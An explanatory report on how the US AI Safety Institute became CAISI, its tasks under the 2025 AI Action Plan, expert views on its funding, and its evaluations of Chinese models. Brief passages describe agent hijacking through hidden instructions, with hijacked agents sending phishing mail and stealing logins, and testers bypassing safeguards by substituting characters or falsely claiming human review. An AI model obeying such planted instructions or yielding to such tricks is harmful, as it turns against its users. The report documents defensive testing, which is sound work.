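# Just Security's assessment of CAISI's role in the 2025 US AI Action Plan

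## The AI Safety Institute, its 2025 renaming and the tasks the Action Plan gave CAISI

The US government's office for testing advanced AI models was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until autumn 2026. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The office began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* gave CAISI a part in sixteen of its recommendations. Writers at Just Security, an online forum on national security law and policy, welcomed those tasks but said CAISI would need money, skilled staff and a basis in law to carry them out.

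### AISI from 2023 to early 2025

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on November 1, 2023, two days after the president signed an executive order on AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), said the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, above all by evaluating the most advanced models. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how secure it is or how it behaves. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. The department also wanted standards for safety, security, testing and authenticating AI-generated content, as well as environments where researchers could study new risks and address known ones. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence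 Safety Institute* (2023), also listed algorithmic discrimination and privacy among the institute's subjects.

In May 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategic vision for the institute. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, its two principles were that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The problems Raimondo listed were that frontier AI had no standard metrics, that methods for testing and validating it were immature, and that coordination within and between countries was limited.

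AISI could not order companies to do anything. "We're not a regulatory organization," its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Kelly described testing, guidance and research as parts of one cycle. Research into why models produce their outputs and which safeguards work would improve the tests and guidance, and the tests would raise new research questions. Days before the interview, AISI had released voluntary draft guidance on preventing the deliberate misuse of powerful models, for instance in cyberattacks or in making chemical and biological weapons. It contained seven objectives and 21 best practices. A consortium of 280 companies, universities, civil-society groups and other organisations helped inform the work.

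Kelly gave two reasons for a company to cooperate with an office that had no power over it. The first was self-interest, since a serious accident could become one of the biggest obstacles to innovation. The second was the government's expertise. Defense and intelligence agencies know things about cyberattacks that AI developers may not, and the same is true of the departments that work on biological risks.

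AISI signed its first formal agreements on August 29, 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company's memorandum of understanding set up access for AISI to its major new models before and after public release, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Early access makes pre-deployment testing possible, so a developer can fix problems before release. AISI planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute) to send both companies suggestions for safety improvements. The agreements were voluntary, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding.

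AISI's position was just as insecure. The Commerce Department had created it by administrative decision, and the Center for AI Policy warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that the department could change its scope or eliminate it the same way. The group wanted Congress to codify AISI, which means establishing the institute and its duties in law so that the executive branch could not abolish or redirect it alone. By the group's count, AISI had only $10 million in funding for fiscal year 2024, less than the UK, the EU, Canada or Singapore had announced for their institutes. The House Science Committee recalled in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) that it had passed a bill in 2024, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, to authorize a similar center. The bill did not become law.

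On his first day in office, in January 2025, President Trump rescinded the Biden executive order whose tasks AISI had been set up to support. The institute survived, but it was not included in that winter's AI summit in Paris and narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, according to the Axios article *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*.

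### The renaming of June 3, 2025

The title of that article suggests that the administration at first planned to keep the word "safety" in the office's name. Axios reported on May 29 that an early draft of the press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before, including international engagement. The office had a different name five days later.

On June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to reform AISI into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and added, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." It is unclear which standards he meant, because AISI never had the power to impose any. The department made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and collaborative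 research, and listed six duties. They compare with AISI's earlier work as follows.

| Subject | AISI, 2023–2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluations of frontier models, before release where possible, across a range of risks | Unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
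| Guidelines | Standards and guidance on safety, security and testing | Guidelines and best practices on security; help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed |
| Adversaries' AI | Not listed | Assessments of its capabilities, its adoption, hidden weaknesses and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Alignment of work with institutes in allied countries | Opposition to burdensome foreign regulation; US dominance of international standards |
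| Other agencies | Use of expertise from across the government | Joint development of evaluation methods and joint assessments |

CAISI kept most of the AI Safety Institute's structure and functions. It stayed inside NIST, and it would still test models and rely on developers to give it access.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" narrows the institute's focus, and the department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This may change the testing of frontier models less than it appears to, since Kelly had named cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as leading concerns in 2024, and the words "such as" leave the department's list open. But "demonstrable" does seem to push aside dangers that testers cannot yet show in an existing model, which were part of the reason for founding safety institutes. The new list also omits the social harms on AISI's first list,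 such as discrimination. The department's statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

CAISI's added duties concern other countries. It was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people use foreign AI, and look for backdoors, which are concealed features that let an outsider gain access to a system or change its behavior. Its diplomatic role changed more sharply. AISI's founders had wanted it to align its work with that of partner institutes abroad, whereas CAISI was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The six duties are still on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page after the second renaming, with "SI" in place of "AI".

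### The dispute over what the new name meant

Paulo Carvão, a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and a former IBM executive, responded the next day. Carvão (2025) thought the administration had kept its commitment to standards but moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick said both that CAISI would hold AI to national security standards and that those standards would not limit innovators.

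A month later, his reading was more pessimistic. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) saw the renaming as a move between two competing visions of AI governance, from one that emphasizes long-term risk and public accountability to one that puts innovation, speed and competitiveness first. They said security is measurable and well documented but potentially narrow, while "safety" implies a wider commitment that includes long-term and catastrophic harm. They also pointed to OpenAI's March 2025 proposal to the White House to reimagine AISI as a single "front door" to the government for AI companies. The phrase "primary point of contact" in the June statement is similar, but the resemblance doesn't prove that OpenAI's request produced it.

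Their other evidence is weaker on this point. They analyzed 10,068 public comments on the future Action Plan and found that 41% of Big Tech submissions favored acceleration, while close to 94% of civil-society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. These figures show what commenters wanted from AI policy in general, but they are not much of a guide to what CAISI's testers would do differently.

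Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took nearly the opposite view. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and reports that he credited bipartisan support for it. He cited the focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluations and risks from domestic and foreign models. Carson also wanted Congress to give CAISI enough resources and authority to do its job, and describing the change as bipartisan continuity suits that request.

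The mission text partly supports both readings. Carson's fits the duties on testing, voluntary agreements and guidelines, which AISI's staff would have recognized. Carvão's fits the omission of social harms, the insistence on demonstrable risks and, above all, the duty to resist foreign regulation, which does not follow from AISI's two principles. On the wider trend, the Congressional Research Service wrote cautiously in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the federal focus on safety "appears to be shifting toward security concerns". On balance, the technical work seems to have continued under a different purpose. Carvão and his co-authors went further and wrote that the rebrand "codifies governing intent", but the new mission was not written into law. A commerce secretary announced the change, and a later one could reverse it the same way.

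### CAISI's tasks in the Action Plan

The White House published the Action Plan on July 23, 2025, seven weeks after the renaming. The plan recommends policy actions for federal agencies, many of them with a named leader. Sixteen of the actions involve CAISI. It is the sole leader or convener of four, all of which concern evaluation, and it shares the lead on another four. It has a supporting or advisory role in four that other agencies lead, and is one of several participants in the last four, which have no clear leader. None of the sixteen has a budget or a deadline.

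#### Evaluation

Under the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem," the Action Plan sought to spread testing beyond CAISI. NIST, including CAISI, was to publish guidelines and resources that federal agencies could use to evaluate AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with existing law. CAISI alone was to convene meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers would share lessons on building evaluations. The White House named NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to lead work on the underlying science of measurement, without mentioning CAISI separately.

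The White House wrote that regulators should over time explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. CAISI would remain a body that writes guidelines, but an agency with legal powers could give its methods more force by using them.

The plan also gave CAISI two research tasks. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, was to lead a program with CAISI and the NSF on interpretability (how models work inside), control (how people keep AI systems under human direction) and adversarial robustness (how systems withstand deliberate attack). CAISI was also to help coordinate a hackathon with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSF and academic partners, in which researchers would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, use control and security flaws. The White House justified the research program by saying that developers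 often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes its behavior hard to predict where lives are at stake. AISI could have given the same reason, which supports Carson's side of the argument.

#### Standards

The Action Plan gives CAISI a shared or advisory role in all of the standards work. CAISI is to lead jointly with the rest of NIST, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council, in collaboration with industry, on technical standards for high-security AI data centers. These data centers have to withstand attacks by the most capable states. NIST, including CAISI, is also to work with AI and cybersecurity companies so that standards, response frameworks and technical tools for incident-response teams cover AI failures. The Director of National Intelligence is to lead work on a standard for AI assurance within the intelligence agencies,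 with CAISI only as a consultant.

This work is close to what NIST has traditionally done, and the White House made some of it political. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that use AI. CAISI had no named role in that revision. The international campaign against burdensome regulation was one of CAISI's duties in June, but in July the White House assigned it to the State and Commerce departments, again without mentioning CAISI.

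#### National security

CAISI's clearest authority is over three sets of evaluations:

- CAISI leads evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with help from agencies that know about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. This list of weapons is longer than the one in June.
- It also leads assessments of adversaries' AI systems in American infrastructure and the wider economy. Testers were to look for hidden vulnerabilities, backdoors and malign foreign influence, and to compare American and foreign capabilities. Much of the wording comes straight from Lutnick's list.
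- Under a separate heading on free speech, CAISI leads research on whether Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. It was to publish the results "as appropriate", which leaves a good deal to its discretion.

The White House justified the first of these tasks by arguing that the United States leads in AI, so adversaries are likely to soon have the dangerous capabilities found in American models. But CAISI was to do this work "in partnership with" developers, and the White House did not require any of them to submit a model, so even CAISI's most important task still depended on voluntary agreements.

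CAISI was to share its remaining security tasks with other organizations. It would build and maintain national security evaluations with security agencies and research institutions, a recommendation that appears twice in the Action Plan, once for frontier models and once for biosecurity. It was also one of five bodies that would gather and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. It shared the lead with the Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies in helping AI developers protect their technology against hackers and disloyal insiders.

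Under the Action Plan, the Department of Homeland Security was to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, in collaboration with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, so that operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about threats to AI systems. Revised government playbooks for cyber incidents would also require agencies' security chiefs to consult CAISI and others where appropriate.

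The Action Plan's only item on CAISI's own capacity was about recruitment. The White House asked federal agencies to prioritize hiring leading AI researchers, and named CAISI, NIST, the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which would all be looking for much the same people. Kelly had hired Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training language models on human feedback, as AISI's head of safety, and her interviewer remarked that such researchers could earn vastly more in the private sector. The White House proposed no special pay or hiring powers to help CAISI compete with private employers.

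## What Just Security's writers and other experts said in July and August 2025

Just Security published its main assessment of the Action Plan, by Sam Winter-Levy, on July 25, 2025, two days after the White House released the plan. Winter-Levy is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Just Security's contributors include former officials, academics and people who work in civil society, according to the page for its podcast episode *Decoding Trump’s AI Playbook* (2025). They write under their own names, so the judgment on CAISI is Winter-Levy's and not an institutional position.

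### Just Security's coverage of the plan

The coverage began on March 18 with an article by Clara Apt and Brianna Rosen of Just Security about responses to the White House's request for comments. The comment period had ended three days earlier, according to NITRD, the federal computing research program that helped gather the responses. In April Rosen interviewed Joshua Geltzer, who was legal adviser to the National Security Council under President Biden, about the Trump administration's emerging AI strategy.

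In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan Is Coming*, published by Just Security on July 18, Geltzer posed six questions for readers to ask once the plan came out. They covered the plan's scope, energy and infrastructure, AI's harm to people (mainly lost jobs), export controls, America's place in the world and contested legal issues such as copyright. None concerned CAISI or model testing, though Geltzer did warn that the more subjects the plan covered, the harder it would be to settle the tensions among them. His list may simply reflect what people in Washington were debating that month, but it suggests that even a well-placed observer did not expect CAISI's large role in the plan.

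After the release, Rosen, Geltzer and Winter-Levy discussed the plan on the podcast with Jenny Marron, director of policy and engagement at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Just Security introduced the episode by asking what role the government should have in steering AI responsibly and whether the country was building the right guardrails.

### Winter-Levy's argument about CAISI

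Winter-Levy named CAISI in just two sentences of Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, both in a passage on the misuse of AI. He observed that the administration avoided the word "safety" in the plan, as many senior officials did when they spoke, but still wanted to prepare for dangerous uses of powerful models. His main example was CAISI's evaluations of the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from cyberattacks. He also mentioned research on interpretability and control, investment in biosecurity and a center for sharing information about AI incidents.

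"Much of this is welcome," he wrote, adding that the federal government would need "the personnel, expertise, and authorities" to achieve many of these goals. He wrote that CAISI in particular would need adequate resources and codification by Congress. He did not say how much money or how many people would be adequate, or what a law should contain.

Winter-Levy thought the administration was moving in the opposite direction. It had done little to fix federal hiring, and DOGE's job cuts often hit probationary employees, who tend to be younger and better with technology. The administration's hostility to research funding and universities was also inconsistent with the plan's urgency about AI research. He acknowledged that the Pentagon's research agency and the national laboratories might still be able to fund useful work.

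This evidence supports the condition about resources, although it covers the whole government and Winter-Levy gave no figures for CAISI. It is probably quite relevant to CAISI, since an office less than two years old would have had many recent hires. It does not address codification, for which he gave no separate reason.

Winter-Levy also overstated CAISI's role in one respect. He wrote that CAISI would run the "evaluations ecosystem" and that national security tests would be part of it. AGORA's copy of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists five actions under that heading and names CAISI in only two. Among the others, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would invest in testbeds, where researchers try out AI systems in secure, realistic conditions, and the Commerce Department would convene a NIST consortium to develop measurement techniques. CAISI does lead the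 national security evaluations, but they come under a different heading.

The mistake matters a little, because it makes the whole ecosystem seem to depend on CAISI's budget. The Energy Department could build testbeds even if CAISI got no funding, though cuts to research funding could stop that work too. The mistake doesn't affect Winter-Levy's argument about weapons and cyberattacks.

### What codification could and could not secure

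Codification would keep a later commerce secretary from closing CAISI or changing its mission with a press statement. It might also help with recruitment, because people are less likely to leave well-paid jobs for an office that could disappear. One drawback is that Congress would be setting fixed duties for a technology that changes much faster than legislation does.

Codifying CAISI would not guarantee it funding. Congress normally funds programs in two steps. An authorization act sets up an office and may recommend a budget, and a separate appropriations act provides the money, usually for one year. Appropriators can provide less than the recommended amount, or nothing. CAISI could therefore end up with many legal duties and too few people to carry them out.

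It would not make CAISI independent either. CAISI would still belong to the Commerce Department, whose secretary could choose its leaders and set its priorities unless Congress restricted those powers. Congress could, for example, give the director a fixed term or require CAISI to publish its results. These protections would matter most when CAISI tested American models, because the Commerce Department also promotes American technology abroad and would have reasons to play down bad results.

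Codification could also leave CAISI's access to models unchanged. If Congress put CAISI into law but kept its agreements with developers voluntary, a company could still refuse a test. Compulsory testing would require a legal duty on developers, which is politically a much bigger step. Winter-Levy's word "authorities" could cover such a duty, but he used it about the federal government in general and did not call for compulsory testing.

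CAISI could also start on the plan's tasks without a new law. AISI had signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic without one, and Congress had already directed NIST to support measurement research and voluntary standards for AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Winter-Levy discussed resources and codification together, but a staff shortage would limit CAISI's testing immediately, while the lack of a law would harm the office only if someone in the administration wanted to close or redirect it.

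### Agreement about money and staff

Other experts had reached much the same view of CAISI's needs within days of the release. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) used the phrase "personnel, expertise, and authorities" two days before Winter-Levy did, in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025). He used it to describe what is needed to guard against national security risks from frontier models, and thought both parties should make this a priority. He was more enthusiastic than Winter-Levy and did not mention job cuts. His ten highlights included the standards work by CAISI and other agencies, and the plans to support the science of evaluation, which he described as still in its infancy.

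Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien came even closer to Winter-Levy's argument in the reactions published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They were excited that the plan mentioned CAISI 17 times, because CAISI's survival had been uncertain until about six weeks earlier. They wrote that CAISI would need adequate resources to carry out its national security tasks, and that it was not codified in law, although members of Congress had proposed bills to do so. Their wording is so similar to Winter-Levy's that the three statements probably reflect a view already common among AI policy analysts in Washington, rather than three independent assessments.

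Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a science and innovation policy think tank, gave a staff estimate that the others left out. On a *Scaling Laws* podcast recorded hours after the plan's release (Frazier, Egan and colleagues, 2025), he said he thought CAISI had around 20 people, "a shoestring budget" and no official authorization, and that Congress might be about to cut its funding. He thought the plan's tasks, together with those Lutnick had announced in June, were far beyond its resources. These were estimates made in conversation, but even with 30 people, CAISI would have had fewer than two for each of the sixteen recommendations that involved it. Fist's estimates are better evidence for Winter-Levy's condition about resources than anything in Winter-Levy's own article.

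Fist also thought that agencies were very unlikely to carry out particular recommendations unless an executive order made them mandatory and set a deadline. Marron said in her comments for IAPS that the three executive orders President Trump had signed to accompany the plan covered only the parts that promoted and accelerated American AI. She asked whether the security measures would get orders too, and warned that agencies with reduced budgets and staff would have to make tradeoffs.

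An executive order would have been quicker than the route Winter-Levy proposed, because the president could set deadlines for CAISI's tasks without waiting for Congress. But it could not have given CAISI new appropriations, and a later president could revoke it, as Trump had revoked Biden's.

Cara Labrador of IAPS made more specific suggestions about staffing. She proposed a reserve corps of AI experts who already held security clearances, so that the government would not spend months hiring them during a crisis. She also wanted to expand the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and other organizations, to include for-profit companies. This would give CAISI people with recent experience building frontier models, but CAISI would have to keep them from evaluating their own employers' products, which could be difficult when so few companies develop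 such models.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, collected comments from seven of its experts in Brandt, Duffy, Doshi and colleagues' *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump’s AI Action Plan*. None of them named CAISI, but Michael Horowitz worried, much as Winter-Levy did, that agencies might not follow through on the plan, because the White House had specified no funding and was cutting science and technology research inside and outside government.

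### Missing leaders, deadlines and consequences

Some critics were more concerned about who would carry out the plan than about any one office. Mark Montgomery and Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, found the plan ambitious and at times thoughtful, but described many parts as "incomplete or unrealistic" in *White House's AI Action Plan Fails to Say Who Will Do the Work* (2025).

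The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published *America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch* on July 28. By its count, about a third of the plan's recommended actions had no lead agency. It also said that the plan had no timelines, and that it was unclear whether there would be new money or whether agencies had enough technically skilled staff. It described the joint research program on interpretability, in which CAISI was a partner, as a start that lacked the necessary urgency and scale.

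The complaint about missing leaders applies a little less to CAISI, since only a quarter of the recommendations involving it lack a clear leader. The complaints about deadlines and money apply to all of those recommendations.

A week later the same institute published *A Deep Dive Into the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* (Bailey, 2025), a summary of a panel discussion. The panelists liked the plan's direction, but they too listed limited technical talent and inadequate funding among the main risks. One of them, Miles Brundage, had led policy research at OpenAI and founded an organization that promotes independent evaluations of AI. He favored having private auditors check frontier models for safety and security, much as accounting firms check a company's books. He saw this as a middle way between industry self-regulation and heavy-handed government control.

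John Bailey wrote in his summary that the White House championed this model in the plan, but the plan's section on evaluations does not mention private auditors. Private auditors could still help with CAISI's shortage of staff, since developers could pay them and CAISI could concentrate on setting standards for them. They would be less suited to the most sensitive tests, because private firms generally lack the classified knowledge about weapons that Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, saw as one of the government's main advantages.

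Writing with colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations, Jessica Brandt welcomed the evaluations of frontier models. But she said it was unclear what would happen when an evaluation showed that a model had crossed a danger threshold, a problem that more funding would not solve. The leading developers had promised to pause deployment if they lacked sufficient safeguards, but nobody had agreed on what those safeguards should be or who would decide whether they were sufficient. On *Scaling Laws*, Brandt guessed that a model capable of causing real-world harm at scale might be 18 to 24 months away.

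Even if CAISI met Winter-Levy's conditions, with ample funding and a basis in law, it could find that a new model would help someone build a biological weapon and still have no power to delay its release. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security expert who wrote in the same collection, wanted the administration to go beyond evaluating systems in partnership with developers. She suggested starting with restrictions on the most likely ways language models could provide dangerous information.

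Others wanted developers to disclose more. Oscar Delaney of IAPS argued that the models American companies use internally are ahead of those of adversaries, and that transparency may be critical for dealing with the risks of these internal models. He recommended legal protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic welcomed the plan's stronger safety testing and called for transparency standards as a next step. Its response was an example of the qualified support that Winter-Levy had noticed among companies worried about advanced AI.

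### More optimistic views and a narrower role for CAISI

Not everyone thought CAISI's resources were the main issue. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published a large collection of reactions, *Experts React* (2025), in which no contributor mentioned CAISI. Navin Girishankar expected early successes because the private sector already had the people, money and products it needed. He worried about tariffs, a shortage of workers, the effects on jobs, coordination across the government and scattered responsibility for exports. Matt Pearl also stressed coordination, and said the White House would have to empower a skilled group of officials to convene the agencies and make final decisions.

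James Lewis was the most favorable of the CSIS experts. He approved of the plan partly because it did not obsess over potential AI risks, which he considered often imaginary. Anyone who shares that view would see an underfunded CAISI as a small problem. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies, was optimistic for a different reason. On *Scaling Laws*, he said CAISI was clearly going to survive and would have a lot of work to do. When the other guests raised its lack of money, he replied that the plan contained far fewer directives than Biden's executive order, so perhaps some resources were left over. Fist's estimate of the budget makes that unlikely.

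Michael Depp of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, wrote in its *Noteworthy* (2025) that CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points were "a great first step". He wanted the government to also support companies, nonprofits and hobbyists who release versions of those models with the censorship removed.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was the most important optimist. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research center, he was one of the plan's three authors. He described CAISI's future in a July 30 interview, CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). He agreed that the government was responsible for evaluating the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but said this should not drive AI policy. When he discussed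 who would do the work, he spoke of experts at the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

On CAISI, he emphasized the science of measurement. He said the state of the art in testing for biological risks was to have a biologist question a model and review its answers, which provides some information but is slow and hard to standardize across countries. CAISI was to work out how to measure models reliably, and industry could then use its methods. A bank, for instance, could check that a model would not leak its customers' data.

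A week after the plan's release, Kratsios, who co-wrote it, described a narrower role for CAISI than Winter-Levy did, and a narrower one than in the plan, which has CAISI lead the national security evaluations. Developing methods is compatible with leading evaluations, since better methods would improve them, but the two roles would require very different resources. An office that mainly develops methods could manage with a modest team of scientists, while one that tests every important new model for several kinds of weapons risk needs many more people, security clearances and computing power. Winter-Levy assumes the larger role in calling for adequate resources.

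## July 2025 to May 2026: more testing on a small budget

CAISI published its first evaluation under the Action Plan on September 30, 2025, ten weeks after the plan's release. The evaluation covered DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had set off a rapid rise in the use of Chinese AI that January.

### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

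The differences in security were much larger. One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. NIST calls this a key area of CAISI's research. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

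Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The jailbreak result supports a warning to companies that build products on DeepSeek's models. The hijacking result is harder to interpret, because a ratio of 12 doesn't show how often the attacks worked. Lutnick's claim was weakest on cost. CAISI found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But seven months later, CAISI's cost results mostly favored DeepSeek.

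In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That seems a little ungenerous. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports no gain on one cyber benchmark but a rise from 36.7% to 50.5% on the other, and Kimi slightly outscored GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. Kimi agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese but only 7% in English, so an English-only censorship test would have missed most of the problem.

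CAISI published its method in more detail when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The method is based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyze exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

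CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, giving equal weight to five subjects. It then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. These are some of the scores from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
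| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Expert science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Overall ability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4, so its odds of solving a given task were about twelve times as high. V4 performed much like GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so CAISI put DeepSeek that far behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested a gap of only about two months.

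CAISI's estimate is probably the better of the two. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and some of the benchmarks were private, so V4 was less likely to have seen the answers in training. CAISI also checked that it was running the model correctly by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own results. But the estimate relies on a single ability score, and V4's results varied so widely by subject that a different mix of subjects would have produced a different lag. V4 matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test and trailed it by 33 to 39 points on cyber challenges, program translation and abstract puzzles.

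Some of the scores are also less certain than they look. CAISI estimated V4's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. It limited how much text models could process in the software and cyber tests, and some models might have done better with a higher limit. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench because CAISI has kept it private. The eight-month gap is between publicly released models, so it is weak evidence about the systems that companies in either country were using internally.

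CAISI compared V4's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its criteria for similar ability and price. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI published this result even though it undercut what Lutnick had said in September, which is some evidence that its testers were not just producing numbers to suit the department.

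The evaluations covered the Action Plan's questions about capabilities and censorship fairly well but did less on backdoors. None of the three announcements reported a search for backdoors. Limited funding may not be the only reason, since how to test for them is still an open research problem.

### The agreements of May 5, 2026

CAISI could download the Chinese models, but it needed the developers' permission to access unreleased American ones. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) described the agreements as fulfilling the administration's July 2025 pledge to work with companies to vet their models for national security risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit CAISI's new mission.

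The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release, test them again afterwards and do other research with the developers. Microsoft and CAISI planned to develop shared datasets and testing procedures, and to look for unexpected behavior. Microsoft announced a parallel agreement with the UK AI Security Institute in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

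Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers cannot tell whether it could have carried out the attack. That ability matters because a user may find a jailbreak, or a thief may steal the model and remove its safeguards. Testing only versions with reduced or no safeguards would overstate the danger from ordinary use, so CAISI also needs to test the safeguards. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that, in the center's earlier work with Anthropic, testers got past the safeguards by substituting characters or by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, and that Anthropic fixed both weaknesses.

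Other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. Its members regularly give feedback, and evaluators from across the government can join the tests. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where these experts can use what they know about weapons and cyberattacks.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. That is a lot for a small office, but NIST did not explain how thorough a test had to be to count, so a quick check of one skill and a month of testing on biological weapons could each count as one evaluation. NIST also did not give a starting date, so the total may include work from before the renaming.

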